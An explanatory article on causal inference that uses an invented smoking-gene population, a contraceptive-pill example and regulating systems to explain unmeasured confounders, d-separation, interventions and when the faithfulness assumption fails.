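# The causal faithfulness assumption, unmeasured confounders and spurious causal links

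## How a hidden gene could make harmless smoking look harmful

Causal inference is the study of how to work out what causes what, usually from statistics, and how to predict the effects of changing something. Its basic difficulty is that two things can go together in a population although neither causes the other. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the stock example of ice cream sales, which rise and fall with violent crime because both go up in hot weather. The association is real but spurious, meaning that it does not come from either variable causing the other. The weather is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect. A researcher with temperature records can allow for it. An unmeasured confounder (also "hidden" or "latent") is much harder to deal with because it is missing from the data.

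Inferring causes without experiments requires assumptions about how causes relate to statistics. One common assumption is causal sufficiency, which means that the variables under study include every common cause of any two of them. Another is faithfulness, which means that every statistical independence in the population comes from the causal structure and not from effects that happen to cancel. Strictly speaking, a hidden confounder violates causal sufficiency and affects faithfulness only in particular ways, though people often say that it "breaks" faithfulness.

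The usual illustration is a hypothetical gene that makes people want to smoke and separately causes lung cancer. With such a gene, smokers would get more cancer than non-smokers even if smoking were harmless. Real smoking does cause lung cancer, and the gene is only a simple case to reason about. Decision theorists use the same story as a puzzle about whether to smoke when smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Smoking Lesion* calls the puzzle the "smoking lesion", and the philosopher Reuben Stern calls it "Big Tobacco's Dream".

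### An invented population

This example uses an invented population of 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 (30%) carry an invented gene, G. Among carriers, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Lung cancer develops in 10% of carriers and 1% of non-carriers. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers have the same risk, so by stipulation, smoking (S) has no effect on cancer (C) in this population.

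That makes 2,400 smokers and 600 non-smokers among the carriers, and 1,400 smokers and 5,600 non-smokers among the rest. Applying the two risks gives these counts:

| | Smokers | Cancers | Risk | Non-smokers | Cancers | Risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers of G | 2,400 | 240 | 10% | 600 | 60 | 10% | 1 |
| Non-carriers | 1,400 | 14 | 1% | 5,600 | 56 | 1% | 1 |
| Everyone | 3,800 | 254 | 6.7% | 6,200 | 116 | 1.9% | about 3.6 |

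An epidemiologist who knows who smokes and who has cancer, but doesn't know about the gene, has only the bottom row of the table. Smokers have a cancer risk of 6.7% and non-smokers 1.9%. The risk ratio, which is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, is about 3.6. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the 3,800 smokers would have had about 71 cancers instead of 254 if they had never smoked, so smoking caused about 183 of the cases. In fact, the same 370 people would have developed cancer even if nobody had smoked.

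The association arises because 63% of smokers carry the gene, compared with just under 10% of non-smokers. Carriers have a 10% risk and non-carriers a 1% risk, so the average risk is 6.7% among smokers and 1.9% among non-smokers. The epidemiologist's arithmetic is correct, and a bigger sample would not help, since the ratio would still be 3.6 in a population of ten million.

The spurious association can be of any size. In the lecture notes *Causal Inference*, the statistician Larry Wasserman gives a toy example of eight people. Four would be healthy whether or not they took vitamins, and four would be unhealthy either way. The healthy four take vitamins and the unhealthy four do not, so vitamin use is perfectly associated with health even though the vitamins have no effect.

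### Reading independences off the graph

The causal graph of the invented population is S ← G → C. A causal graph is a diagram without loops in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly causes Y. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them cravings, G is a direct cause of S in a graph that omits cravings and an indirect cause in a graph that includes them.

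Most of the content of such a graph is in its missing arrows. In the survey article *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) points out that an arrow only allows for an influence of unknown strength, whereas a missing arrow is a claim that the influence is zero. The strong claim in S ← G → C is therefore that S and C have no direct influence on each other.

A person picked at random from the 10,000 has a 3.7% risk of cancer, and learning that the person smokes raises the estimate to 6.7%. If the person is already known to carry the gene, the estimate is 10%, and learning that they smoke doesn't change it. Smoking and cancer are dependent in the population as a whole but conditionally independent given G. In general, X and Y are independent given Z when X adds no information about Y for someone who already knows Z. Philosophers, following Hans Reichenbach, also say that Z "screens off"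 one from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives another example with the same structure, in which a woman's potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. With the entry's numbers, her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on other days, even though the bananas are harmless.

In a graph with three variables, one can see the conditional independence by inspection. For larger graphs, one can use a general rule called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). One lists every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and then checks whether each path is open or blocked. This depends on how the arrows meet at the variables along the path.

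- In a chain, X → Z → Y, the path is open until someone conditions on Z. A light switch closes a circuit and the circuit lights a bulb, so switch and bulb go together. Among occasions when the circuit is closed, though, the position of the switch is no further help in guessing whether the bulb is lit.
- In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the path is again open until someone conditions on Z. This is the gene's position.
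- In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the path starts out blocked, and conditioning on Z opens it.

People find colliders strange. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell explain them with two fair, independent coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. Among the tosses on which the bell rang, the probability that the first coin landed heads is 2/3. It falls to 1/2 if we learn that the second coin landed heads, and rises to 1 if we learn that the second landed tails, because at least one coin must have landed heads. Selecting cases by the coins' common effect has made them dependent. Selecting by something further downstream also makes them dependent. If an unreliable witness reports the bell, and wrongly reports a ring on half of the silent tosses, then the probability that the first coin landed heads is about 0.57 given a report, and falls to 0.5 if we learn that the second coin landed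 heads.

The same problem can arise in real research. Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025), in *D-separation for applied researchers*, take sex and childhood nutrition as independent causes of height. In a study of basketball players, who are mostly tall, the women will tend to have been better nourished than the men, because a badly nourished woman rarely grows tall enough to be in the sample. So a researcher can't prevent spurious associations by adjusting for every available variable, since adjusting for a fork removes one but adjusting for a collider creates one.

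A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains at least one chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or at least one collider that is not in Z and has no effects in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and the graph entails that X and Y are independent given Z. If any path between them is open, X and Y remain connected.

In S ← G → C, the only path between smoking and cancer is a fork at G, which is open unless we condition on G. The graph therefore entails only one independence, that of S and C given G, which the two upper rows of the table show. This independence would hold for any probabilities attached to the arrows, not just 80% and 10%. D-separated variables must be independent, but variables with an open path between them are only very likely to be dependent. Under the faithfulness assumption, they always are.

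### What the graph has to include

D-separation is a mathematical property of diagrams, and applying it to populations requires a further assumption about causes, called the causal Markov assumption. Under this assumption, each variable in a causally sufficient set is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Scheines explains the intuition in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*. Apart from a variable's effects, nothing else in the system provides information about the variable beyond what its direct causes already provide. In a chain of events, what happens next depends on the present state of the system, not on how it reached that state.

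Applied to the invented population, the assumption works like this. The only direct cause of smoking is G, and cancer is not an effect of smoking, so smoking is independent of cancer given G. An equivalent way to state it is that the probability of any combination is a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(g, s, c) = P(g) × P(s | g) × P(c | g)

The chance that a random person carries the gene, smokes and has cancer is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024, or 240 people in 10,000, the first cancer count in the table. All the other counts follow from the five probabilities (0.3, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01).

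One argument for the causal Markov assumption is that it follows from a picture of causation that many scientists already use. If each variable is some function of its direct causes plus its own random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of one another, then the assumption is a theorem. But Spirtes and Zhang (2016), in *Causal discovery and inference*, call it an oversimplification because it attributes all associations to causal relations among the variables. Associations can also come from selection by a common effect, as with the basketball players, or from logic. For example, a country's yearly output is associated with its January output because the yearly figure includes January's. Spirtes and Zhang add that the assumption cannot handle instantaneous two-way interactions, such as gravity in its classical form.

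The important words in the assumption for the gene story are "causally sufficient". A set of variables is causally sufficient if it includes every common direct cause of any two of its members. The set {G, S, C} is causally sufficient, but {S, C} is not, because it leaves out G, which causes both S and C.

Causal sufficiency requires a graph to include every common cause of its variables, but not every cause. Scheines draws a graph of the real world in which smoking causes both yellowed fingers and lung cancer. The graph omits asbestos, which also causes cancer, and the damage to the lining of the airways that may lie between smoking and the disease. Neither omission makes the graph wrong. But if a genetic factor caused both smoking and lung cancer, a graph without that factor would misdescribe the causal structure, however accurate the data on the three variables it did include.

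Suppose an epidemiologist studying the invented population has data only on S and C, and treats the pair as causally sufficient. Under the causal Markov assumption, S and C would be independent if neither caused the other. They are dependent, with a risk ratio of 3.6, so the epidemiologist infers that one causes the other. Since most smokers start long before any tumour appears, the epidemiologist concludes that smoking causes cancer. Each step of this reasoning is valid, and the false arrow from S to C comes entirely from the assumption that the two have no unmeasured common cause.

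The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a double-headed arrow, S ↔ C, to show that two variables have a common cause outside the set of variables in the graph. An analyst who allows for such arrows can't infer from the association alone whether smoking causes cancer.

### Seeing and doing

An insurer who wants to know how likely a smoker in this population is to have cancer can use the epidemiologist's 6.7% without knowing the cause. But that figure is wrong as a prediction of what would happen to people if they took up smoking. The usual notation for distinguishing the two probabilities is due to Pearl. P(C | S = 1) is the probability of cancer among people who are found to smoke, and P(C | do(S = 1)) is the probability of cancer if someone intervened from outside and made everybody smoke.

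In the graph, an intervention on S deletes only the arrows that point into S. Once smoking is compulsory, the gene no longer influences who smokes. The arrow G → C remains, but no path connects smoking to cancer. Conditioning on smoking instead keeps every arrow and restricts attention to people who already smoke, who are disproportionately carriers of the gene.

In *The Effects of Interventions*, the third chapter of their textbook, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the probability after an intervention from the probabilities before it. Write P* for probabilities in the population after the intervention. The derivation then goes:

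1. By definition, P(C | do(S = s)) is P*(C | S = s).
2. Splitting the population by gene, this equals Σ P*(C | s, g) P*(g | s), where the sum runs over carriers and non-carriers.
3. After the intervention S and G are independent, so P*(g | s) is just P*(g).
4. Making people smoke does not change their genes, so P*(g) = P(g). Nor does it change how cancer responds to genes and smoking, so P*(C | s, g) = P(C | s, g).

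The result is the adjustment formula:

P(C | do(S)) = Σ P(C | S, g) P(g)

Anyone with the full table can look up each proportion on the right-hand side. For smokers, the right-hand side equals 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.037. The four numbers are the same for non-smokers, so the risk is 3.7% whether everyone smokes or no one does.

The formula for seeing is P(C | S) = Σ P(C | S, g) P(g | S). It contains the same risks as the formula for doing, so the spurious association comes entirely from the different weights. The formula for seeing weights the carriers' 10% risk by the share of carriers among smokers (63%) or among non-smokers (10%), whereas the formula for doing uses the share of carriers in the whole population (30%) in both cases.

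Adjustment makes an association vanish here, but it can also reverse one. In the textbook's example, the crude recovery rates make a drug look harmful, but adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug, compared with 78.2% if nobody does.

The formula depends on the graph being right. Suppose the column headed "carriers of G" had instead recorded chronic inflammation of the lungs, and that smoking causes the inflammation, which in turn causes the cancer. The graph is now the chain S → G → C. Every count in the table could be the same, and smoking would still be independent of cancer given G, because a chain and a fork entail the same independence. But smoking would now raise the risk of cancer from 1.9% to 6.7%, entirely through inflammation, and someone who adjusted for inflammation would wrongly conclude that smoking was safe. To tell the two cases apart, we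 need to know something that isn't in the table, which is that smoking cannot change the genes people were born with but might well inflame their lungs.

Adjusting for all the direct causes of S is always enough, if they have all been measured, but other variables often work too. The general condition is the back-door criterion, which requires a set of variables that contains no effect of S and blocks every path between S and C that begins with an arrow into S. These paths carry spurious association, while the paths that lead forward from S to C carry the effect itself. Suppose the gene causes cancer only by altering a protein in the lungs, and smoking does not affect that protein. The path is then S ← G → protein → C, and a researcher could adjust for the protein without measuring the gene.

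### When nobody has recorded the gene

The epidemiologist cannot calculate the sum without data on G or a stand-in such as the protein. The calculation requires the cancer risks among smoking carriers and smoking non-carriers, and the share of carriers in the population. The epidemiologist has only a single figure for all smokers, 6.7%, and cannot separate it into the risks for carriers and non-carriers.

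One might hope that enough data on smoking and cancer would pin the answer down indirectly. It would not, and the way to see this is to build several populations that look the same from the outside. Each of the following has 254 cancers among 3,800 smokers and 116 among 6,200 non-smokers:

| Causal story | Risk if everyone smoked | Risk if no one smoked |
|---|---|---|
| The gene causes both; smoking is harmless | 3.7% | 3.7% |
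| There is no gene; smoking causes cancer | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| The gene causes both; smoking protects slightly | 3.4% | 3.9% |

For the protective case, suppose the numbers of carriers and smokers stay the same, and cancer develops in 247 of the 2,400 smoking carriers, 7 of the 1,400 other smokers, 66 of the 600 non-smoking carriers and 50 of the 5,600 other non-smokers. Smoking now lowers the risk in both groups, from 11% to 10.3% among carriers and from 0.9% to 0.5% among the rest. The totals by smoking status are unchanged, so investigators who record only smoking and cancer will eventually arrive at the same two percentages in any of the three populations, however many people they survey.

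Pearl defines a causal quantity as identifiable, under given assumptions, when any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same observable probabilities must also give the same value for that quantity. With the gene hidden, and nothing further assumed, the effect of smoking is not identifiable. There is also no statistical test for confounding. Searching the data for variables associated with both the exposure and the disease is not enough to pick out confounders, because the lung inflammation in the chain S → G → C is associated with both, as the gene is, but is not a confounder. Pearl concludes that statistical methods alone cannot find or correct confounding, and that some judgement about causes has to come first.

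Stronger causal assumptions can sometimes make up for a missing variable. Vafa's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference* discusses a fictional data set of Pearl's in which 85% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have cancer and a genetic confounder is hidden, but the investigators have recorded tar in the lungs. If smoking affects cancer only through tar, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, the investigators can compute the effect of smoking on cancer. In these made-up data, smoking is mildly protective, with a cancer risk of 45% against 50%. Both assumptions about tar are substantial, and the smoking and cancer figures alone could not have established either.

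The more reliable remedy is to assign smoking at random. Suppose an experimenter could toss a coin for each of the 10,000 people and enforce the result. On average, 5,000 people would smoke, 1,500 of them carriers and 3,500 non-carriers, and they would have 150 + 35 = 185 cancers. The 5,000 non-smokers would have the same mix of carriers and non-carriers, and so also 185 cancers. Both risks would be 3.7% and the risk ratio would be 1, so the experimenter would correctly find that smoking is harmless without knowing that the gene exists. The coin toss removes the gene's influence on smoking, which is what deleting the arrow from the gene to smoking represents in the diagram. In any single trial, chance would split the carriers a little unevenly, but that error shrinks as the trial grows, whereas confounding does not shrink as a study gets larger.

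Randomising works only if the intervention directly affects smoking and nothing else. If the experimenter kept half the population off cigarettes with a drug that also damaged their lungs, the comparison would mislead again. Scheines calls this an intervention with a "fat hand". In any case, no one can ethically assign thousands of people to decades of smoking, so researchers studying its effects in humans had to start from figures like those in the bottom row of the table, with no guarantee that the data included every common cause.

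## What the faithfulness assumption requires and when it fails

Investigators usually start with data in which some variables are independent and others are not, and try to infer the causal graph from those patterns. The causal Markov assumption alone can justify adding arrows to the graph but never removing one. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables entails no independences, so no pattern of independence in the data could conflict with it. To conclude that an arrow is missing, investigators need a further assumption, usually faithfulness.

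### From independences to missing arrows

Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov assumption:

- Markov: if the graph d-separates X and Y given Z, then X and Y are independent given Z in the population.
- Faithfulness: if X and Y are independent given Z in the population, then the graph d-separates X and Y given Z.

In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines say that a causal graph and the probability distribution it generates satisfy the faithfulness condition if and only if the Markov condition, applied to the graph, entails every conditional independence in the distribution. Spirtes and Zhang state the assumption only for causally sufficient sets of variables. Pearl calls faithfulness "stability".

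The graph S ← G → C for the invented population of 10,000 entails that smoking and cancer are independent given the gene. Faithfulness requires that there be no other independences. Each pair of variables must be dependent overall, and the gene must stay associated with smoking among people with cancer and with cancer among smokers. The table meets these requirements, so the population is faithful to its graph. Among the 370 people with cancer, for example, 80% of the carriers smoke, compared with 20% of the non-carriers.

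Now suppose an analyst has the same table but doesn't know what the column headed "carriers of G" records. Perhaps it records a chronic cough. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer, raising the risk from 1.9% to 6.7%, and that smoking and cancer both cause the cough at these rates:

| | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who cough | 94.5% | 60.9% |
| Non-smokers who cough | 51.7% | 8.9% |

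This population produces the same table as the gene, apart from rounding. Among people who cough, smokers and non-smokers both have a 10% risk of cancer, and among people who don't, both have a 1% risk. But here smoking does cause cancer. Coughing is a common effect of smoking and cancer, so grouping people by whether they cough creates a negative association between the two. At these rates, it exactly offsets the positive association from the causal effect.

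The graph for the cough story has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it satisfies the Markov assumption. It violates faithfulness, because smoking and cancer are independent given the cough even though an arrow joins them. An analyst who assumes faithfulness will therefore remove that arrow. This leaves three possible graphs: the fork S ← G → C and the chains S → G → C and C → G → S. Choosing among them requires other knowledge.

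Spirtes and colleagues also define a weaker condition, minimality, under which removing any arrow from the true graph would violate the Markov assumption. The cough graph satisfies it. Without the arrow from smoking to cancer, for instance, the graph would entail that smoking and cancer are independent overall, which they aren't. The Markov and faithfulness assumptions together entail minimality, but the cough example satisfies Markov and minimality while violating faithfulness.

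### A pill whose two effects cancel

Germund Hesslow published the best-known example of cancellation in 1976. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) uses it to illustrate cancelling paths. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots) directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of thrombosis. If the harm and the protection are equally large, women on the pill get thrombosis no more often than other women.

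With invented numbers, and with each variable treated as a score with mean 0 and variance 1, the causal relations might be:

Pregnancy = −0.6 × Pill + noise

Thrombosis = 0.3 × Pill + 0.5 × Pregnancy + noise

The noise terms are independent of each other and of the pill, and everything is normally distributed. The direct route from pill to thrombosis contributes 0.3. The route through pregnancy contributes −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. The total is 0, so the pill and thrombosis are independent although the pill affects thrombosis by two routes. These are the correlations an investigator would find in a very large sample:

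| Pair | Correlation | Correlation with the third variable held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pill and pregnancy | −0.60 | −0.63 |
| Pregnancy and thrombosis | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Pill and thrombosis | 0 | 0.25 |

An investigator who assumes faithfulness, and has no other information, would reason as follows:

1. The pill and thrombosis are independent, so no arrow joins them.
2. The other two pairs are dependent whether or not the third variable is held fixed, so an arrow joins each of them.
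3. If pregnancy were the middle of a chain or a fork, the pill and thrombosis would be associated overall and independent given pregnancy. The data show the opposite, so pregnancy must be a collider.

The resulting graph is pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis, in which blood clots cause pregnancy. It implies exactly the independence found in the data. A larger sample would only make the investigator more confident that there is zero association between the pill and thrombosis.

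The wrong graph correctly predicts that putting everybody on the pill would leave the average thrombosis score unchanged, since the two routes cancel. Other predictions from it are badly wrong. The investigator would expect preventing pregnancy by some other method to have no effect on thrombosis, when in fact this would reduce thrombosis. The investigator would also tell women who cannot become pregnant that the pill carries no risk of thrombosis for them, but the pill raises their risk directly and cannot lower it by preventing pregnancy.

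Anyone who knows that thrombosis doesn't cause pregnancy can rule out the collider, and would then find that no remaining graph is faithful to the data. Without such outside knowledge, as Marx and colleagues point out, this kind of violation is undetectable from the independences alone. Some cancellations along longer paths are detectable. If pregnancy raised the risk of thrombosis only through a clotting factor that the investigator had also measured, the same cancellation would produce a pattern of independences that fits no graph. All the variables in this example are in the data, but a hidden confounder can also supply one of the cancelling routes.

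### Three arguments for assuming faithfulness

Spirtes and Zhang give three reasons to prefer a faithful explanation of an independence to one that relies on cancellation, unless there is evidence to the contrary. All three apply to the choice between the gene and the cough.

One difference is that the faithful graph explains the independence structurally. In the gene story the independence holds whatever the probabilities are, but in the cough story it depends on the four cough rates. If 90% of smokers with cancer coughed, instead of 94.5%, the cancer risk among people without a cough would be 1.8% for smokers and 1.0% for non-smokers, and the independence would disappear. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) makes a similar point, that a causal theory explains the independences its graph entails and leaves any others as brute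 facts. Under faithfulness, the graph entails every independence, so none is left unexplained.

Another reason is that causal effects have zero probability of cancelling exactly if their strengths are drawn from a smooth probability distribution.

The remaining reason is simplicity. The gene story has five free probabilities, while the cough story has seven: one rate of smoking, two cancer risks and four cough rates. The two extra probabilities must take exactly the right values to reproduce a table that the simpler story produces without such tuning.

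These are good reasons for a first guess, but the pill example shows their limits. The false graph explains the independence structurally, has two causal coefficients where the true graph has three, and needs no coincidence. An investigator who followed all three arguments would therefore conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Explanatory power and simplicity are reasons to try one hypothesis before another, but they don't establish how often real effects cancel. The claim about probability is relevant to that question, and most of the mathematical work has been on it.

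Spirtes and colleagues also observe that nearly every causal model they had come across in the social science literature satisfied faithfulness, and that when a model didn't, other researchers treated that as an objection to it. This is evidence about which models researchers are willing to propose. The same pattern would appear if real systems often violated faithfulness and researchers disliked admitting it.

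### How improbable exact cancellation is

The pill model has three coefficients, so each version of it is a point in three-dimensional space. The effects cancel only when the direct effect equals minus the product of the other two coefficients, and the points that satisfy this equation form a curved surface. Because a surface has no volume, a point picked at random from the space, without favouring the surface, has zero probability of landing on it.

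Much the same reasoning works for larger graphs. Each independence that the graph does not entail requires the parameters to satisfy a polynomial equation. That equation does not hold for all parameter values, so its solutions have no volume. A finite set of variables has finitely many possible independences, so the unfaithful points together also have no volume, or Lebesgue measure zero. Spirtes and colleagues proved this for linear models with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. Meek proved it for variables with a finite number of values, such as smoking and cancer, in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (1995), and offered the result as a reply to critics who thought the assumption unreasonable. These theorems cover only exact cancellations. Near-cancellations do take up volume, and Uhler and colleagues found in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal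 inference* (2013) that this volume can be surprisingly large.

Researchers widely believed that faithfulness was just as typical for other kinds of model, but nobody had proved it until *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2026). A Bayesian network consists of a graph and, for each variable, a rule that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. The paper's most general theorem is nonparametric, meaning that it places no restriction on the form of these rules. The paper shows that faithful distributions are typical among all those that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph.

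"Typical" here means that the faithful distributions form a dense and open set among those that satisfy the Markov condition. Dense means that every distribution satisfying the condition, even one with a perfect cancellation, has faithful distributions arbitrarily close to it. For example, changing the pill's direct effect from 0.3 to 0.3001 breaks the cancellation. Open means that any distribution satisfying the condition is faithful if it is close enough to a faithful one. If the direct effect is 0.4, small changes will not produce a cancellation. Two distributions are close if their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is small.

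The proof has two main parts, openness and density. For openness, Boeken and colleagues use the fact that if a sequence of distributions all have a conditional independence and converge in total variation, the limit has it too. A dependent distribution therefore can't have independent ones arbitrarily close to it. For density, they take an unfaithful distribution and mix into each of its rules a small share of the corresponding rule from another network with the same graph, in which the missing dependence is present. The mixture has the dependence whenever a certain polynomial in the size of that share is nonzero. Since the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, it has only finitely many zeros, and a small enough share avoids them all. Repeating the argument for each of the finitely many dependences that faithfulness requires gives the theorem.

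Boeken and colleagues define this kind of typicality by openness and density rather than probability, because the space of all distributions has infinitely many dimensions and no standard notion of volume. They warn that a set can be negligible in this sense and still have positive volume. For example, the Smith–Volterra–Cantor set, a subset of the numbers from 0 to 1, has an open, dense complement but a total length of 1/2. The result also depends on how distance between distributions is measured. Under a weaker notion of closeness, which is more directly related to what statistical tests can detect, the faithful distributions are no longer open in general. Boeken and colleagues recover the theorem under this notion only for well-behaved families, such as distributions whose densities are bounded and do not change too abruptly.

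All of these theorems take the graph as given, including its missing arrows. But a missing arrow also means that a coefficient is exactly zero. If every pair of variables could have an arrow between them and every coefficient came from a smooth distribution, the probability that any arrow was missing would be zero, and there would be no independences to learn from. So someone who relies on the measure-zero argument has to hold that a single effect can easily be exactly zero, while a sum of two effects almost never is. That position is reasonable because there may be no mechanism by which one thing affects another, but this reason comes from the argument from structural explanation rather than from the geometry.

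The philosopher Holly Andersen makes a different objection in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013), comparing unfaithful systems to rational numbers. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, so a real number picked at random would almost certainly not be rational. But people come across rational numbers constantly, because the numbers they encounter aren't picked at random. The theorems give the probability of a cancellation if causal strengths are drawn from a smooth distribution, and whether they are depends on the system.

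### Switches, copies and thermostats

Zhang and Spirtes (2008) report in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that practitioners tend to accept the Markov assumption and regard faithfulness as more likely to fail. Philosophers have argued about both assumptions, and Nancy Cartwright's 2001 work is often cited in that debate. Critics have several kinds of system in mind, not all of which involve two causal routes whose effects cancel out.

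In a hypothetical example, a staircase light has a switch at each end of the stairs and should be on when exactly one switch is up, a relation called exclusive-or. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, and faulty wiring makes the light do the opposite of what it should 10% of the time. Seeing either switch alone doesn't help someone predict the light, which is on half the time whether that switch is up or down, but someone who sees both switches can predict it with 90% accuracy.

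Every pair of variables is independent here, so an investigator who assumes faithfulness will remove all the arrows. But a graph with no arrows entails that all three variables are jointly independent, in which case both switches would be up and the light on 12.5% of the time. This happens only 2.5% of the time, so an investigator who checks all three variables together will notice that the graph is wrong. Marx and colleagues show that repairing the graph is harder, because the pattern is symmetrical and the data fit equally well if the light and one switch determine the position of the other.

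The staircase light is consistent with Meek's theorem, because the independence disappears if the switches are not exactly fair. If each switch is up 60% of the time, the light is on 42% of the time when the upstairs switch is up and 58% of the time when it is down. But exact fairness is hardly a coincidence when someone sets the switches by tossing a coin, as experimenters often do to assign treatments.

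Many patterns of independence fit no graph. Petr Šimeček gives the number of patterns that discrete distributions over four variables can produce as 18,300. There are only 543 ways to draw arrows among four labelled variables without a loop, and many of these graphs entail the same independences as one another, so graphs can represent less than 3% of the patterns. *Categoroids* (2022), citing the mathematician Milan Studený, also puts the number that graphs can represent at a few hundred. The small share is sometimes taken as a sign that faithfulness is a very strong assumption, and it is strong in the sense that probability theory alone gives no reason to expect a pattern that fits a graph. But these counts don't measure how often each pattern occurs, because a pattern that needs a perfect balance of probabilities counts as much as one that any two unrelated variables produce.

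Deterministic relations cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the investigators of the invented population also have the results of a genetic test that is never wrong. The gene causes the test result, so the graph gains an arrow from G to a new variable, T. Anyone who knows the test result knows the gene, so smoking is independent of the gene given the test result. Smoking is also independent of the test result given the gene. An investigator who assumes faithfulness will therefore conclude that no arrow connects smoking to either the gene or the test. The same happens with cancer. The resulting graph connects smoking to nothing, although 80% of carriers smoke and only 20% of other people do.

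Deterministic relations also have measure zero, because a test that was wrong even once in a thousand times would break these exact independences. They are still common, because people create them whenever they record the same quantity twice or calculate one variable from others. Relations that nobody has noticed are the dangerous ones, since investigators can allow for those they know about. Boeken and colleagues mention an extended version of d-separation, introduced by Geiger and others in 1990, that takes known deterministic relations into account.

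The most serious objection concerns systems that regulate themselves. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a room with a thermostat. Opening a window lets in cold air and also makes the thermostat turn up the heating. If the heating exactly offsets the cold air, the window has no net effect on the temperature. The graph has the same shape as the pill's, but here the thermostat is designed to produce the cancellation. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) makes the general point that unfaithful models are vanishingly unlikely to arise by chance, but people can build them on purpose.

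Andersen argues that evolution also produces mechanisms whose effects cancel. An organism has to keep its internal state steady while its surroundings change. Even if the strengths of its internal mechanisms once varied at random, organisms whose mechanisms balanced badly died sooner and left fewer offspring. Selection would then concentrate the strengths around the values that cancel, which a smooth distribution rules out.

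Andersen's main example is the sea slug. Species that live on reefs, where the saltiness of the water hardly changes, need only a mechanism that exchanges salt and water with their surroundings. Species in estuaries, where saltiness varies widely with the tides and seasons, can also seal off the mantle, the outer covering of the body, and their muscle cells have two separate pumps that together keep sodium and potassium in balance. Andersen concludes that the saltiness of the water and the animal's internal state are independent over the whole range the animal normally encounters, although several causal routes connect them. That would be a more serious problem for the faithfulness assumption than the pill example, where the cancellation depends on a single set of values.

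The sea slug supports the claim that organisms evolve mechanisms that compensate for changes, but it is weaker evidence that the compensation is exact. An animal that seals itself off cuts the causal connection with the water, so there is no arrow while it stays sealed, and the independence doesn't violate faithfulness. The pumps are a better example of balancing, but the physiological study that Andersen quotes, by Berger and Kharazova (1997), reports that the concentrations of both ions fall in dilute water and rise in salty water. The pumps must therefore hold steady something like the balance between the ions, and an investigator who measured either concentration would see the effect of the water.

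Defenders of faithfulness can reply more generally that real regulation is never perfect. A thermostat reacts a little late, so a small dependence always remains. Andersen accepts that many violations may be only apparent in this sense but denies that this helps. If a cell restores its balance 50 milliseconds after a disturbance and the instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, the readings will almost always miss the disturbance, and the data will show an independence that the system doesn't have. Something similar happens when a system oscillates around its target and the instrument takes readings in step with the oscillation. A well-chosen experiment would expose the dependence, just as disconnecting the thermostat would expose the effect of the window. But the investigator would need to know that there is a thermostat to choose that experiment, and was hoping to learn this from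 the data.

Andersen recommends starting the study of any self-regulating system by expecting at least one misleading independence, but doesn't claim that all biological systems are unfaithful, or that all the relations within one are. The recommendation seems right, and it fits with the theorems, which don't cover systems that somebody designed or that natural selection has tuned.

### Is faithfulness a convention?

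Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) grant that investigators need some assumption of this kind but question why it should be faithfulness. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, they compare it with a rival they call covariance-faithfulness, which replaces independence with the absence of linear correlation. Two variables have a partial correlation of zero given Z if no correlation remains after a linear regression of each on Z. Covariance-faithfulness holds when two variables have a partial correlation of zero given Z in exactly those cases where Z d-separates them in the graph.

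For linear models with Gaussian noise the two conditions are the same. In general neither implies the other, and Kugler and colleagues give an example in each direction. The simpler one has three variables:

X1 = N1

X2 = X1 + N2

X3 = 2X1 − X2 + N3

The noise terms N1, N2 and N3 are independent and non-Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. X1 causes X2, and both cause X3. X2 lowers X3 directly, but X1 raises both, and these two contributions to their correlation cancel: the covariance of X2 and X3 is 2 × Cov(X1, X2) − Var(X2) = 2 − 2 = 0. An investigator who looks only at correlations will therefore remove the arrow from X2 to X3 and, as with the pill, wrongly infer a collider, this time at X1.

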